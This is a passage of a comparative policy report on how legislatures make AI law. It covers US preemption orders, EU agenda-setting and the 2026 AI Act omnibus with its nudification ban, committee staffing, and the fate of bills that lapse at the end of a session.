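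Trump's powers over states are much weaker. After the 2025 defence bill left out preemption, he announced a "ONE RULE" order, according to StateScoop, and signed it on 11 December. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

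An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and companies must normally obey the state law until then. Congress has given no agency a general power over AI, but an agency's rule can override state law where Congress has given the agency that power. The privacy group EPIC's claim that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is therefore a little too strong. The order can also have an effect without a court victory if state legislators drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or protect a grant.

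Another order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials can therefore make a voluntary arrangement compulsory when an older law gives them a suitable power. A statute written for the purpose could define when they may hold back a model and give developers a right to appeal.

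The accord of 29 September relied on companies' consent. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed it with Trump after a month in which Republican senators had blocked two AI safety bills. On 3 December the White House said that six companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Congress could hardly have passed a law that quickly. But the commitments don't cover companies that did not sign, and signatories can withdraw. Regulators might be able to act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then misled customers about it, but they could not order the audit itself. A statute could require audits of every large developer and set a penalty for refusing.

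### Bargains and unread pages

Large combined bills are easier to defend than their reputation suggests, because they remove the risk of broken promises that hampers vote trading in Cox's imaginary legislature. Both halves of a bargain become law at the same time. The June offer depends on this, since supporters of child safety measures would be unwise to accept preemption in December in exchange for a promised vote in March.

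Combined bills also save a lot of time. Debating just twenty of the 2026 act's AI provisions separately under suspension of the rules would have taken the House more than 13 hours. In the Senate, a determined opponent could have used up to 30 hours on each provision after a single cloture vote, or 600 hours in all.

The drawback is that members vote on provisions they have not examined. The House committee released the final 2026 text, more than 3,000 pages long, on a Sunday night, and the House passed it the following Wednesday. To read it all before the vote, a member would have had to read over 40 pages an hour without sleeping. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the 2025 reconciliation bill and then said that she had not known about its ban on state AI laws and would have opposed the bill because of it. The bill had passed by one vote, so her opposition could have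 defeated it, although party leaders might have found another vote.

Defenders can answer that members rely on committees to read bills for them, and that much of the defence bill has been through a committee by December. This is a fair answer for a provision that either chamber has already passed, but not for the preemption proposal of late 2025, which had no published text. Senators could remove the earlier ban because reconciliation allows votes on amendments after debating time runs out, while the defence compromise usually comes to the floor with no chance to amend it.

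Congress could allow a separate vote on any addition that neither chamber had passed before. That would take little time and would make it much harder to hide a provision. It would also let members keep the parts of a bargain they like and strike out the rest, so fewer people would agree to bargains. A separate vote still seems worthwhile for preemption, which would undo laws that many states have already passed.

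## Starting and steering AI law from the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament usually have to wait for the European Commission to propose a law, whereas members of Congress can write a bill themselves and then look for a way to get it voted on. Members of the Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal and can then change it substantially, sometimes to cover a harm that the Commission left out.

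### Why members cannot introduce laws

According to *The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (Best, 2021), the Commission got its near-monopoly on proposing laws so that an independent body would consider the general interest and offset the differences in size between member countries. Small countries have some reason to like this arrangement, since Germany elects 96 of the Parliament's 720 members and Malta elects six.

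The Commission has both positive and negative agenda control, and it keeps much of it after making a proposal. It can change the text, and the Council needs unanimity to amend it against the Commission's wishes. The Commission can also withdraw the proposal until the Council has acted. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission must give reasons for withdrawing a proposal and may not use withdrawal as a general veto.

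In June 2022, the European Parliament voted 420 to 117 to call for a direct right to propose legislation, according to its *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*. Granting that right would require a change to the EU treaties, which every member country would have to ratify.

### What members can do instead

A member who wants rules on companion chatbots can try to get Parliament to ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The request needs a majority of all members, which is 361 votes, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the Commission refuses, *Article 225* requires it only to "inform the European Parliament of the reasons". The two institutions have also agreed deadlines of three months for an answer and one year for a proposal, according to *The European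 Parliament as legislator*.

Parliament can also adopt a non-binding report, which needs only a majority of the votes cast. In November 2025 it voted 483 to 92 for a report calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions. The vote showed the Commission how much support such a law would have, but the Commission did not have to propose one.

Members have more power once a proposal exists. A committee can rewrite any part of it and add new provisions, provided they relate to the text. If time is short, Parliament can vote to treat the proposal as urgent, which lets it skip the committee report and vote in plenary within days. It did this in April 2025 to postpone companies' sustainability reporting duties, and the postponement took effect 50 days after the Commission proposed it. The ordinary route is slower but gives members time to find mistakes and write amendments.

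Parliament and the Council each adopt a position and then settle their differences in a trilogue with the Commission. The negotiators work from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the agreed wording. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, and the country holding the presidency leads for the Council. Parliament and the Council hardly ever reopen the agreed text. A new provision therefore has a better chance of becoming law if one of them includes it in its position before the trilogue begins.

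The Commission limits how many proposals reach the European Parliament, so plenary time is seldom the main shortage. It lists its plans in an annual work programme, normally published in the autumn. The list of new initiatives for 2025, as reproduced on eu.dk, the Danish parliament's EU information site, has 45 numbered entries, several of which are non-legislative strategies. Other annexes list the pending proposals that the Commission still wants passed and those it intends to withdraw.

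### Two requests in October 2020

On 20 October 2020, Parliament adopted two Article 225 requests on AI. The first, drafted by the Spanish socialist Iban García del Blanco, dealt with ethics and asked for binding rules on high-risk AI, including human oversight and national supervisors. The second, by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, asked for a law on who pays when AI causes harm.

The Commission proposed the AI Act 183 days after Parliament requested legislation on AI ethics. Paulo Rangel, who drafted Parliament's 2022 report on the right of initiative, named AI among the areas where the Commission had responded to such requests, according to Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*. The ethics request may have influenced the details of the Act, but AI was already on the Commission's agenda. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI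 legislation in 2019, before she became Commission president, and the Commission had published a white paper on AI in February 2020.

The liability request is a better test because the Commission was less eager to do what Parliament asked. Voss wanted strict liability for high-risk systems, meaning that whoever operated one would pay for the harm it caused even if they had done nothing wrong. The Commission took 708 days, almost twice the agreed year, and proposed something milder.

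Under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. But courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. These powers would have helped people challenge automated decisions, since a rejected job applicant, for example, can't normally see how the software ranked the candidates.

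The proposal made little progress while legislators finished the AI Act, whose definitions it used. In February 2025 the European Commission listed the directive for withdrawal in a work programme meant to make Europe "faster and simpler", because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Voss, who was by then steering the directive through committee, objected. Parliament could not block the withdrawal by a vote, and the Commission formally withdrew the directive that October.

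Another EU law makes up for part of the loss. In 2024 the EU updated its law on defective products to cover software, and the new rules apply from 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they usually won't help someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.

### How often requests lead to proposals

The European Parliament's 2022 resolution *Parliament's right of initiative* reports that the Commission had not properly followed up most of the requests for legislation that Parliament had adopted since 2011. A draft amendment to that resolution, available on Parltrack, cites a study written for Parliament by Maurer and Wolf (2020) and states that up to 2019 the Commission had delivered legislative proposals in response to requests in only "a minority of cases" and had practically never met the deadlines.

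This way of counting is generous to the Commission. It would count both 2020 AI requests as successes, although the Commission was already planning the AI Act and later abandoned the liability law. Counting only requests that led to a law that would not otherwise have existed would give a much lower figure, but would be much harder.

The record may have improved since. In 2019, von der Leyen promised to answer Article 225 requests with a legislative act, subject to the usual tests of whether the EU should act, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament’s right of legislative initiative* (2020). In the plenary debate of June 2022, a speaker said that her Commission had kept the promise with "only one or two understandable exceptions" (European Parliament, 2022). That was a politician's estimate, made before the Commission withdrew the liability directive.

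### Algorithmic management at work

Parliament used Article 225 again on 17 December 2025 to request legislation on software that assigns, monitors or evaluates people's work. It passed the request by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). The 451 votes in favour were 90 more than the request needed.

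The majority was large partly because the request had become vaguer. The employment committee had asked for a "legislative" proposal, but the European People's Party (EPP), Parliament's largest group, on the centre-right, got that word deleted. Agence Europe's *European Parliament called on European Commission for a 'proposal'*, a correction to its earlier report, explains that Parliament asked only for a "proposal". The Commission was deadlocked internally over whether to put such rules in its planned Quality Jobs Act, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought the ambiguity was unlikely to end that deadlock.

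The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, a week before the three-month deadline. It repeated its promise to answer such requests with a legislative act, but made this depend on consultations with employers and unions. It did not name a law on AI at work. It also pointed out that data protection law and the AI Act already covered part of the subject. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) called the reply "real doublespeak".

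The criticism is fair, but Parliament had made it easy for the Commission to reply evasively. When its programme has limited room, the Commission can safely postpone a request whose supporters disagree about whether they want binding rules. A narrower request, such as one for a right to have a person review an automated dismissal, might have won fewer than 451 votes but been harder to avoid.

### A start date that forced a decision

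The Commission has less power to choose what comes next when an existing law contains a deadline. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI used to choose job applicants or decide on loans and benefits, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The duties for the first group were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later.

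By 2025 the preparations were behind schedule. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply did not yet exist and that countries were late to name their supervisory authorities. So if lawmakers did nothing, duties that many governments and companies wanted to avoid would take effect, which is the kind of reversion point that Adler and Wilkerson describe.

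On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to existing digital laws. The high-risk duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The proposal had to become law within 256 days, or the original start date would apply.

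The hurry limited the Commission's preparation. It held a four-week call for evidence that autumn and did no separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical. That description fits poorly with its estimate that they could save businesses and public bodies up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that saving, €222.75 million, came from removing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understood AI. Niestadt records that the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the proposals because it thought they went far beyond targeted changes. Industry groups welcomed the delay, and some wanted a longer one.

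Parliament sent the proposal to its internal market and civil liberties committees instead of using its urgent procedure. It did not announce the proposal in plenary until 19 January 2026, 61 days after the Commission submitted it, according to PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. The committees replaced the flexible start with fixed dates. Because the committee route was slower, the text was still open to amendment when a scandal broke that winter.

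### How the nudification ban got in

The Commission's proposal contained nothing on nudification tools. The Grok scandal followed in January 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that people generated at least 6,700 sexual images with the chatbot between 5 and 6 January.

A group of 57 members of Parliament pressed for a ban. In the Council, France and Spain led the effort, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the omnibus unless it included the ban. The threat was credible because four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a proposal under the Council's voting rules, and these four have about 46 percent. Anyone who wanted the high-risk duties postponed before August therefore had a strong reason to agree to the ban.

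The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March, and the main centre-left and centre-right groups in Parliament agreed to do the same on 11 March. That day, the Commission also confirmed that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of producing sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Next Web says this admission gave the amendment its political impetus. It can't have prompted the Council's move if it came a day later, though it may have helped in Parliament.

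The AI Act also required the Commission to review the list of banned practices regularly, and the Commission had missed a deadline for this in August 2025. The Commission would not have foreseen Grok's new feature in a timely review, but it could have considered nudification apps, which had existed for years. The members and governments who added the ban could do so without a Commission proposal for it, but only because the Commission had already opened the AI Act to amendment for another reason. It might not have done so if the standards had been ready on time.

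### What the final law bans and delays

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. By including audio, the ban goes further than the British offence of 2025.

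A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of using a general image generator and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The preamble suggests measures such as refusing certain prompts and filtering the output. This second test matters most for a product like Grok, whose maker did not design it to undress people. The ban does not cover cartoons or edits that reveal nothing more of the person, such as changing the background. Fines for breaking the Act's bans can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

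The ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The same regulation delayed the duties on AI used in hiring, lending and benefits by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It therefore protected people from nudification tools within months but delayed protection for people who face automated decisions by more than a year.

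Michael McNamara, an Irish member and one of the two rapporteurs, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that the omnibus extended deadlines while "strengthening protections where possible". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, urged Parliament in *AI Omnibus deal* to reject the whole agreement as a rushed weakening of safeguards. Members who agreed with EDRi about the delay but wanted the ban had to vote on both together. Parliament passed the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

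### Faster than the AI Act

The AI Act took almost five times as long as the omnibus that amended it. The omnibus dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

| Step | AI Act | AI omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council position | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 |
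| Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Trilogue agreement | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's final adoption | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Total | 1,198 days | 250 days |

Parliament and the Council moved faster on the omnibus than on the AI Act, and they saved most of that time before the trilogue. Parliament needed 784 days to reach a position on the Act and 127 on the omnibus. The trilogue took 178 days for the Act and 42 for the omnibus.

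Part of the difference is that the omnibus could use the work already done on the AI Act. The Act's negotiators had to decide what counted as AI, which uses to restrict and who would enforce the rules, and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 they had to add rules for general-purpose models. But the deadline clearly affected the last steps of the omnibus. When negotiators reached their deal in May, they aimed to have the law formally adopted before 2 August, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Legislators had the regulation enter into force three days after publication, which left six days to spare. The usual twenty-day wait would have taken it past the date it was meant to change.

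### Broad laws first, narrow harms later?

The EU appears to have legislated in the opposite order from Britain. It passed a general AI law in 2024 and banned nudification tools in 2026, whereas the British parliament has created several narrow offences and has never had a government AI bill. The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws plausibly explains the difference. A new EU law requires long preparation and agreement among 27 governments and a parliament with no fixed majority, so it makes sense for the Commission to cover many harms in one proposal. Members of the European Parliament cannot enter a two-clause bill in a ballot, as Laura McClure did in New Zealand.

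Criminal law is a good test of this explanation because the monopoly is weaker there. A quarter of the member countries, now seven, can jointly propose EU laws on criminal justice. The EU may set minimum rules for only a few kinds of serious cross-border crime, including computer crime and the sexual exploitation of women and children, and national parliaments decide the rest.

The order of events in criminal law does not fit the theory well. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on violence against women that required every member country to make sharing sexual deepfakes without consent a crime, at least where it was likely to cause serious harm. The directive entered into force on 13 June 2024, seven weeks before the AI Act, a broader law that the Commission had proposed earlier. However, the narrow deepfake offence passed as one article in a larger law, much as Baroness Owen's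 did in Britain.

The broad AI Act came first if one goes by the date when rules take effect. Its first bans applied from February 2025, while countries have until June 2027 to write the deepfake offence into their criminal codes. Some countries legislated well before that deadline. France made sharing sexual deepfakes an offence in May 2024, and Italy made harmful deepfakes a crime in September 2025. These national laws are the closest equivalent to the British offences, but a comparison of Brussels with Westminster leaves them out.

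The division of powers between the EU and its member states explains the pattern better than the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws does. The AI Act and the omnibus both rest on the EU's power to improve the single market, which suits rules for products that companies sell in all 27 countries but not an offence committed by one person against another. If the monopoly were the main obstacle to narrow AI laws, governments would probably have used their right to propose criminal legislation together. No group of them appears to have done so for an AI offence, and they can legislate at home with much less trouble.

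The Commission's monopoly on proposing laws matters more for harms that national criminal law cannot easily reach. Only the Commission could revive the liability directive or propose EU-wide rules on algorithmic management, and it has declined or delayed on both, even though Parliament voted for action by a wide margin. The EU has adopted narrow rules on automated decisions when the Commission chose to propose them. For example, the 2024 directive on platform work gives delivery riders and drivers rights over the software that manages them.

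The nudification ban shows how EU and national law divide a single harm. Its restrictions on use apply to "deployers", a term the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells a nudification app in the EU now risks a fine worth millions, but a pupil who uses one at home to make a fake nude of a classmate does not break the AI Act. National law determines whether the pupil has committed a crime.

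## Committee and staff capacity

A committee examining a bill may have too little time to meet, too few staff, or staff who don't know the subject. If several committees claim the same bill, work on it may be delayed until someone decides between them. Money can pay for more staff, but it does little to relieve a crowded timetable or settle a dispute over jurisdiction.

### One committee at a time for backbench bills

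In the House of Commons, several committees can examine government bills at once, but private members' bills normally go through committee one at a time. The standing order in UK Parliament's *Public bill committees* bars the Committee of Selection, the MPs who choose committee members, from nominating a committee on a private member's bill while another such committee is still active. A minister can make an exception by tabling a motion in support of the extra committee. A sponsor who isn't ready can let another bill go ahead, but must then wait for that bill's committee to finish.

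These committees have no deadline for reporting, so waits can be long. If the House sends three backbench bills to committee in the same week, and the committees sit one after another for four weeks each, the third sponsor waits eight weeks to start. By then few Fridays may be left. A committee like the one on Afzal Khan's bill, which kept meeting without being able to debate a clause, could hold up every bill behind it. Ministers would then decide whether any other backbench bill could go ahead of it.

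The committee also has limited means of gathering evidence. According to the Hansard Society, the sponsor supplies the names of MPs willing to serve, so they can recruit colleagues who know about AI. But the Institute for Government notes that the committee usually can't call witnesses, so those colleagues could not question a chatbot company about its age checks.

Public Bill Office officials help individual MPs draft bills and amendments, according to *Legislative Drafting* (2026), an answer from the House of Commons Commission, which runs the House's administration. The MP remains responsible for the result. The officials help put an idea into legal language, but their help does not replace a department's policy work.

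Select committees have more expertise. Their members and staff follow a subject for years, and they can call witnesses and ask for documents. Two of them produced the autumn 2026 reports calling for AI legislation. But select committees do not normally examine bills and cannot schedule them. At Westminster, a temporary committee would go through an AI bill line by line. It could include the MPs who have spent months studying AI, but no rule requires this. In Congress, the European Parliament and New Zealand, the same subject committees investigate problems and amend bills.

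### Fewer committee staff in Congress

House committees have far fewer staff than they did in the early 1990s, as Petersen (2023) found in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*.

| Year | Committee staff | Staff in members' own offices | Leadership staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 | 6,556 | 62 |
| 1992 | 2,233 | 6,932 | 106 |
| 1994 | 1,947 | 7,284 | 112 |
| 1995 | 1,258 | 6,502 | 125 |
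| 2014 | 1,262 | 6,713 | 214 |
| 2023 | 1,170 | 6,680 | 188 |

House committees lost 35 percent of their staff between 1994 and 1995 and have never regained them, while leadership staff have roughly tripled since 1977. Petersen took these figures from House telephone directories, which can omit current employees or list people who have left, and before 2020 he estimated the figures for members' offices from a sample of 45. Small changes therefore mean little, but errors in the directories can't explain a loss as large as the committees'. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which would probably handle a chatbot bill, had 88 staff in 2023 to cover health, energy and telecommunications as well. Senate staff have also moved from committees to members' own offices, according to *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023).

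Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. It had created the office in 1972 to get early warning of the possible effects of new technologies. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It had about 150 staff and $22 million a year when a new Republican majority defunded it, according to the American Institute of Physics. Some critics thought its reports were biased, and others thought they took too long for the pace of lawmaking. The main complaint in 1995 was that OTA duplicated other bodies' work.

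The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of the job. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts, with plans to expand it to 140. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished or continuing assessments since 2019. Eight have "artificial intelligence" in the title and cover subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the data used to train generative models. None of the titles mentions deepfakes, companion chatbots or hiring.

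GAO is also shrinking. Brown, its acting head, asked for a budget that would leave it with 10.2 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal year 2024. In 2025, House members tried to cut its funding nearly in half, according to ArcaMax. The attempt failed. GAO's head at the time had warned that the cut would eliminate 63 percent of the workforce and undo the build-up of scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported.

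In late October 2026, five House members from both parties introduced a bill to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a new name. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which addresses the old complaint that OTA was too slow. The bill does not specify a budget. The most recent funding request was for $6 million, just over a quarter of OTA's last budget, unadjusted for inflation. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one had about two months to pass before the current Congress ended.

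### Which committee owns AI?

No standing committee in Congress has AI as its whole subject, so a bill's remedy largely determines where it goes.

| Main purpose of the bill | Usual House committee | Usual Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over deepfakes or copied voices | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Duties on websites and chatbot companies | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Election deepfakes | House Administration | Rules |
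| Automated hiring | Education and Workforce | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions |
| Automated lending | Financial Services | Banking |
| Technical standards and testing | Science | Commerce |
| Military AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |

Sexual deepfakes fit this division well, because a sponsor can write one bill for a judiciary committee and another for a commerce committee. A law giving people the right to challenge any important decision made by software would fit badly, because it would cover jobs, loans and benefits. Several House committees could claim it, and each chair could delay it. The Speaker can name one committee as primary and set a deadline for the others, but the sponsor needs a Speaker who wants the bill to advance. A sponsor without that support may do better with a bill that covers only hiring.

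The European Parliament had the same difficulty with the AI Act. It took almost eight months after the Commission's proposal, until December 2021, to decide that the internal market and civil liberties committees would share the lead. The committees on industry, legal affairs and culture kept a say over parts of the text. Those months were about 30 percent of the 784 days Parliament took to reach its position, though members could read the proposal and consult people during that time.

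Two rapporteurs, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, had to steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. Members tabled more than 3,000 amendments. Spending five minutes on each would have taken over 250 hours, so the rapporteurs met privately with shadow rapporteurs, the members who follow a law for the other political groups, and merged amendments into compromise texts. Small groups have few members to share this work, so their shadow rapporteurs may be following several laws at once. In the trilogue negotiations, these members and their few assistants faced officials from national governments and the Commission department that had written the proposal. The last round, in December 2023, involved about 36 hours of talks over three days.

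Two committees can share the lead on a law and still work quickly. The same two committees led Parliament's work on the 2026 omnibus, a smaller law with a deadline, and Parliament reached its position in only 127 days.

### Do more staff mean more laws?

Larger staffs seem to help committees get more done. LegBranch's *How committee staffers clear the runway for legislative action in Congress* reports a statistical analysis that controls for other differences that affect committees' output. A 50 percent increase in staff was associated with 25 percent more important bills reported to the House, 19 percent more passed by the House, and 18 percent more hearings. Across all House committees, a 50 percent increase in 2023 would have added 585 staff and still left committees with fewer than they had in 1994.

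Hiring more staff for members' own offices looks much less useful. LegBranch's *Memo* on staff recruitment and pay found no relationship between a House member's effectiveness as a lawmaker and how many legislative staff the member had or how much was spent on them.

Staff experience had a larger effect, though only for some members. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) used House staff records from 1994 to 2008 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Most of the benefit went to committee chairs, who can use an expert's work at once by scheduling a markup, and to newcomers, who need someone who knows how the House operates. Other members gained mainly from having one aide with very long service. Ommundsen (2023) found that Senate committees also got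 more done when their senior staff were more experienced, but experience among junior staff did not have that effect.

None of these studies assigned staff at random. Leaders may give more staff to a committee because they already plan to send it important bills, and experienced aides may prefer to work for members who get things done. The abolition of legislative service organisations, which let members share staff, is somewhat better evidence because individual members did not choose to lose that help. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* links the loss to lower effectiveness. However, the House abolished these organisations in 1995, just as control of the chamber changed parties, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. No study here counted AI bills separately or assessed the quality of the extra laws.

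### Has AI made the queue longer?

AI tools can draft a bill or an amendment in minutes, so committees could receive more text without more time to review it. Nobody has measured this directly at Westminster. Commons officials who help MPs with drafting can use Microsoft's Copilot, but the House keeps no record of whether they do, according to the House of Commons Commission.

MPs introduced 0.6 private members' bills per sitting day in 1997–98 and 1.7 in 2023–24, according to the Institute for Government. Much of that rise probably came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and most of these bills take up almost no debating time. The Commons ballot still has 20 places however many bills AI can write, and New Zealand's biscuit-tin ballot still accepts only one bill from each MP.

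The closest evidence on proposals by ordinary members comes from Sweden. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, collected 30,077 motions from seven parliamentary sessions up to mid-2021 and 28,519 from the next five, the last of which was unfinished. The later sessions averaged about a third more motions. The researchers trained a classifier on older motions and AI versions of them, then ran it on the longer recent ones. It flagged 0.03 percent as AI-written in 2021–22 and 6.5 percent in 2025–26. Even if members would have written none of the flagged motions without AI, these motions would explain well under half of the increase. The classifier may miss AI-written motions that people have edited, and some of the increase may predate the tools.

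For Britain, the same team examined written statements. Ministers issue these, so they are better evidence about departments than about backbenchers. The share with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.4 percent in 2021 to 15.5 percent in early 2026. Hardly anyone in parliament had such tools in 2021, so that year's figure is a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. When the classifier judged whole statements, it flagged only 2.1 percent in 2026.

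Detected AI use in speeches is higher. The Economist's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian edition of its analysis, estimates that AI helped draft about one word in ten in British parliamentary debates. *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the figure was as high as 20 percent in Canada's House of Commons in late 2025. The analysis ran contributions of more than 100 words through Pangram, a commercial detector.

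Dale Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, thought the Canadian figure might be too high because detectors make mistakes and MPs already read out formulaic scripts. Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, ran a good check on this in the Welsh Senedd. The detector Pangram flagged none of 300 extracts from before ChatGPT and 43 of 300 later ones. Members also read out scripts before 2022, so formulaic language alone does not seem to trigger it. The earlier extracts suggest that its false-positive rate is probably below about 1 percent. Other detectors may do worse. The LessWrong essay *how does congressmember use ai* abandoned detectors for US speeches because of false positives and instead counted words that AI overuses, though such counts can't prove who wrote a speech.

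Members and their staff are clearly using AI to write, but it is still mostly a guess whether they are also giving committees more work. The best place to look would be amendments, especially in the House of Lords and the European Parliament, where members can table large numbers of them. Comparing the number of amendments per bill before and after 2022 would be a reasonable start.

### Expertise or willingness?

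Supporters of a revived OTA think Congress doesn't understand technology and therefore legislates badly on it. Mark Takano, the lead sponsor, said that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future", according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). Another sponsor, Sean Casten, said he could not judge cybersecurity as well as he could judge energy technology. At an earlier U.S. House of Representatives hearing, members heard that much outside advice comes from people promoting a point of view, and that neither committee staff nor GAO had filled the gap.

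Committees move quickly when leaders want a bill. The Senate took the DEFIANCE Act from its Judiciary Committee and passed it the same day. More committee experts would not have brought the eleven AI bills waiting for the House floor in September 2026 to a vote. Similarly, LegBranch's *If we want to improve lawmaking* found that chairing a committee gave members no lasting gain in effectiveness, which suggests that the position matters more than what they learn in it.

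The reply works best for harms that are easy to understand. Legislators don't need a technical adviser to see the harm in a fake nude. Deciding which frontier models need testing, and what a test should measure, is much harder, and a committee can report such a bill quickly and still get it wrong. Opponents can also use Congress's lack of expertise as an argument against a bill. When Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's "kill switch" bill, he said Congress needed to understand AI regulation better. It's unclear whether a good committee report would have changed his mind, but he would have needed a different reason to block the bill.

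Lack of expertise therefore looks like a weak explanation for delay in Congress but a better one for poor drafting. The staff studies suggest that expertise and agenda control complement each other, since chairs gain so much from experienced aides. A new technology office would probably help most with bills that a chair already wants to advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) expresses hope that members will bring their questions to such an office early, though its title acknowledges that demand from members is the main difficulty.

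## When the session ends before the bill passes

A bill stuck in committee can die without anyone voting against it. Most unfinished bills lapse when a parliamentary session ends, a government calls an election or a Congress reaches the end of its two years.

### What survives each deadline

| Deadline | What happens to unfinished bills | What can continue | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prorogation, UK | They fall | Government bills | Ministers propose it and the house agrees |
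| Prorogation, Canada | Government bills fall; MPs' own bills continue in the House of Commons | Government bills, from the stage they had reached | The House of Commons |
| Dissolution for an election, UK and Canada | They fall | Almost nothing | Nobody |
| Election, New Zealand | They lapse | Bills named in a reinstatement motion | The new House |
| End of a Congress, US | They die | Nothing | Nobody |
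| European election | Parliament's unfinished work lapses, but the Commission's proposal stands | Files that committees ask to resume | The Conference of Presidents |

At Westminster, ministers largely control carry-over. Only a minister can move the motion in the Commons, and a bill that carries over normally has 12 months from its first reading to finish there. A private bill, which a company, council or other body promotes for its own purposes, can also carry over, but a private member's bill cannot. UK Parliament lists carry-over motions for one private bill in the Lords on 23 April 2026 and in the Commons on 27 April, just before every unfinished private member's bill fell.

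Before a British election, the parties bargain over which bills to finish in Parliament's last few days, a period known as the wash-up. The opposition can stop a contested bill by refusing to speed up its passage.

In Canada, backbenchers' bills survive prorogation, but government bills do not. The government's AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Michelle Rempel Garner's bill on deepfakes and online platforms survived until an election was called 76 days later.

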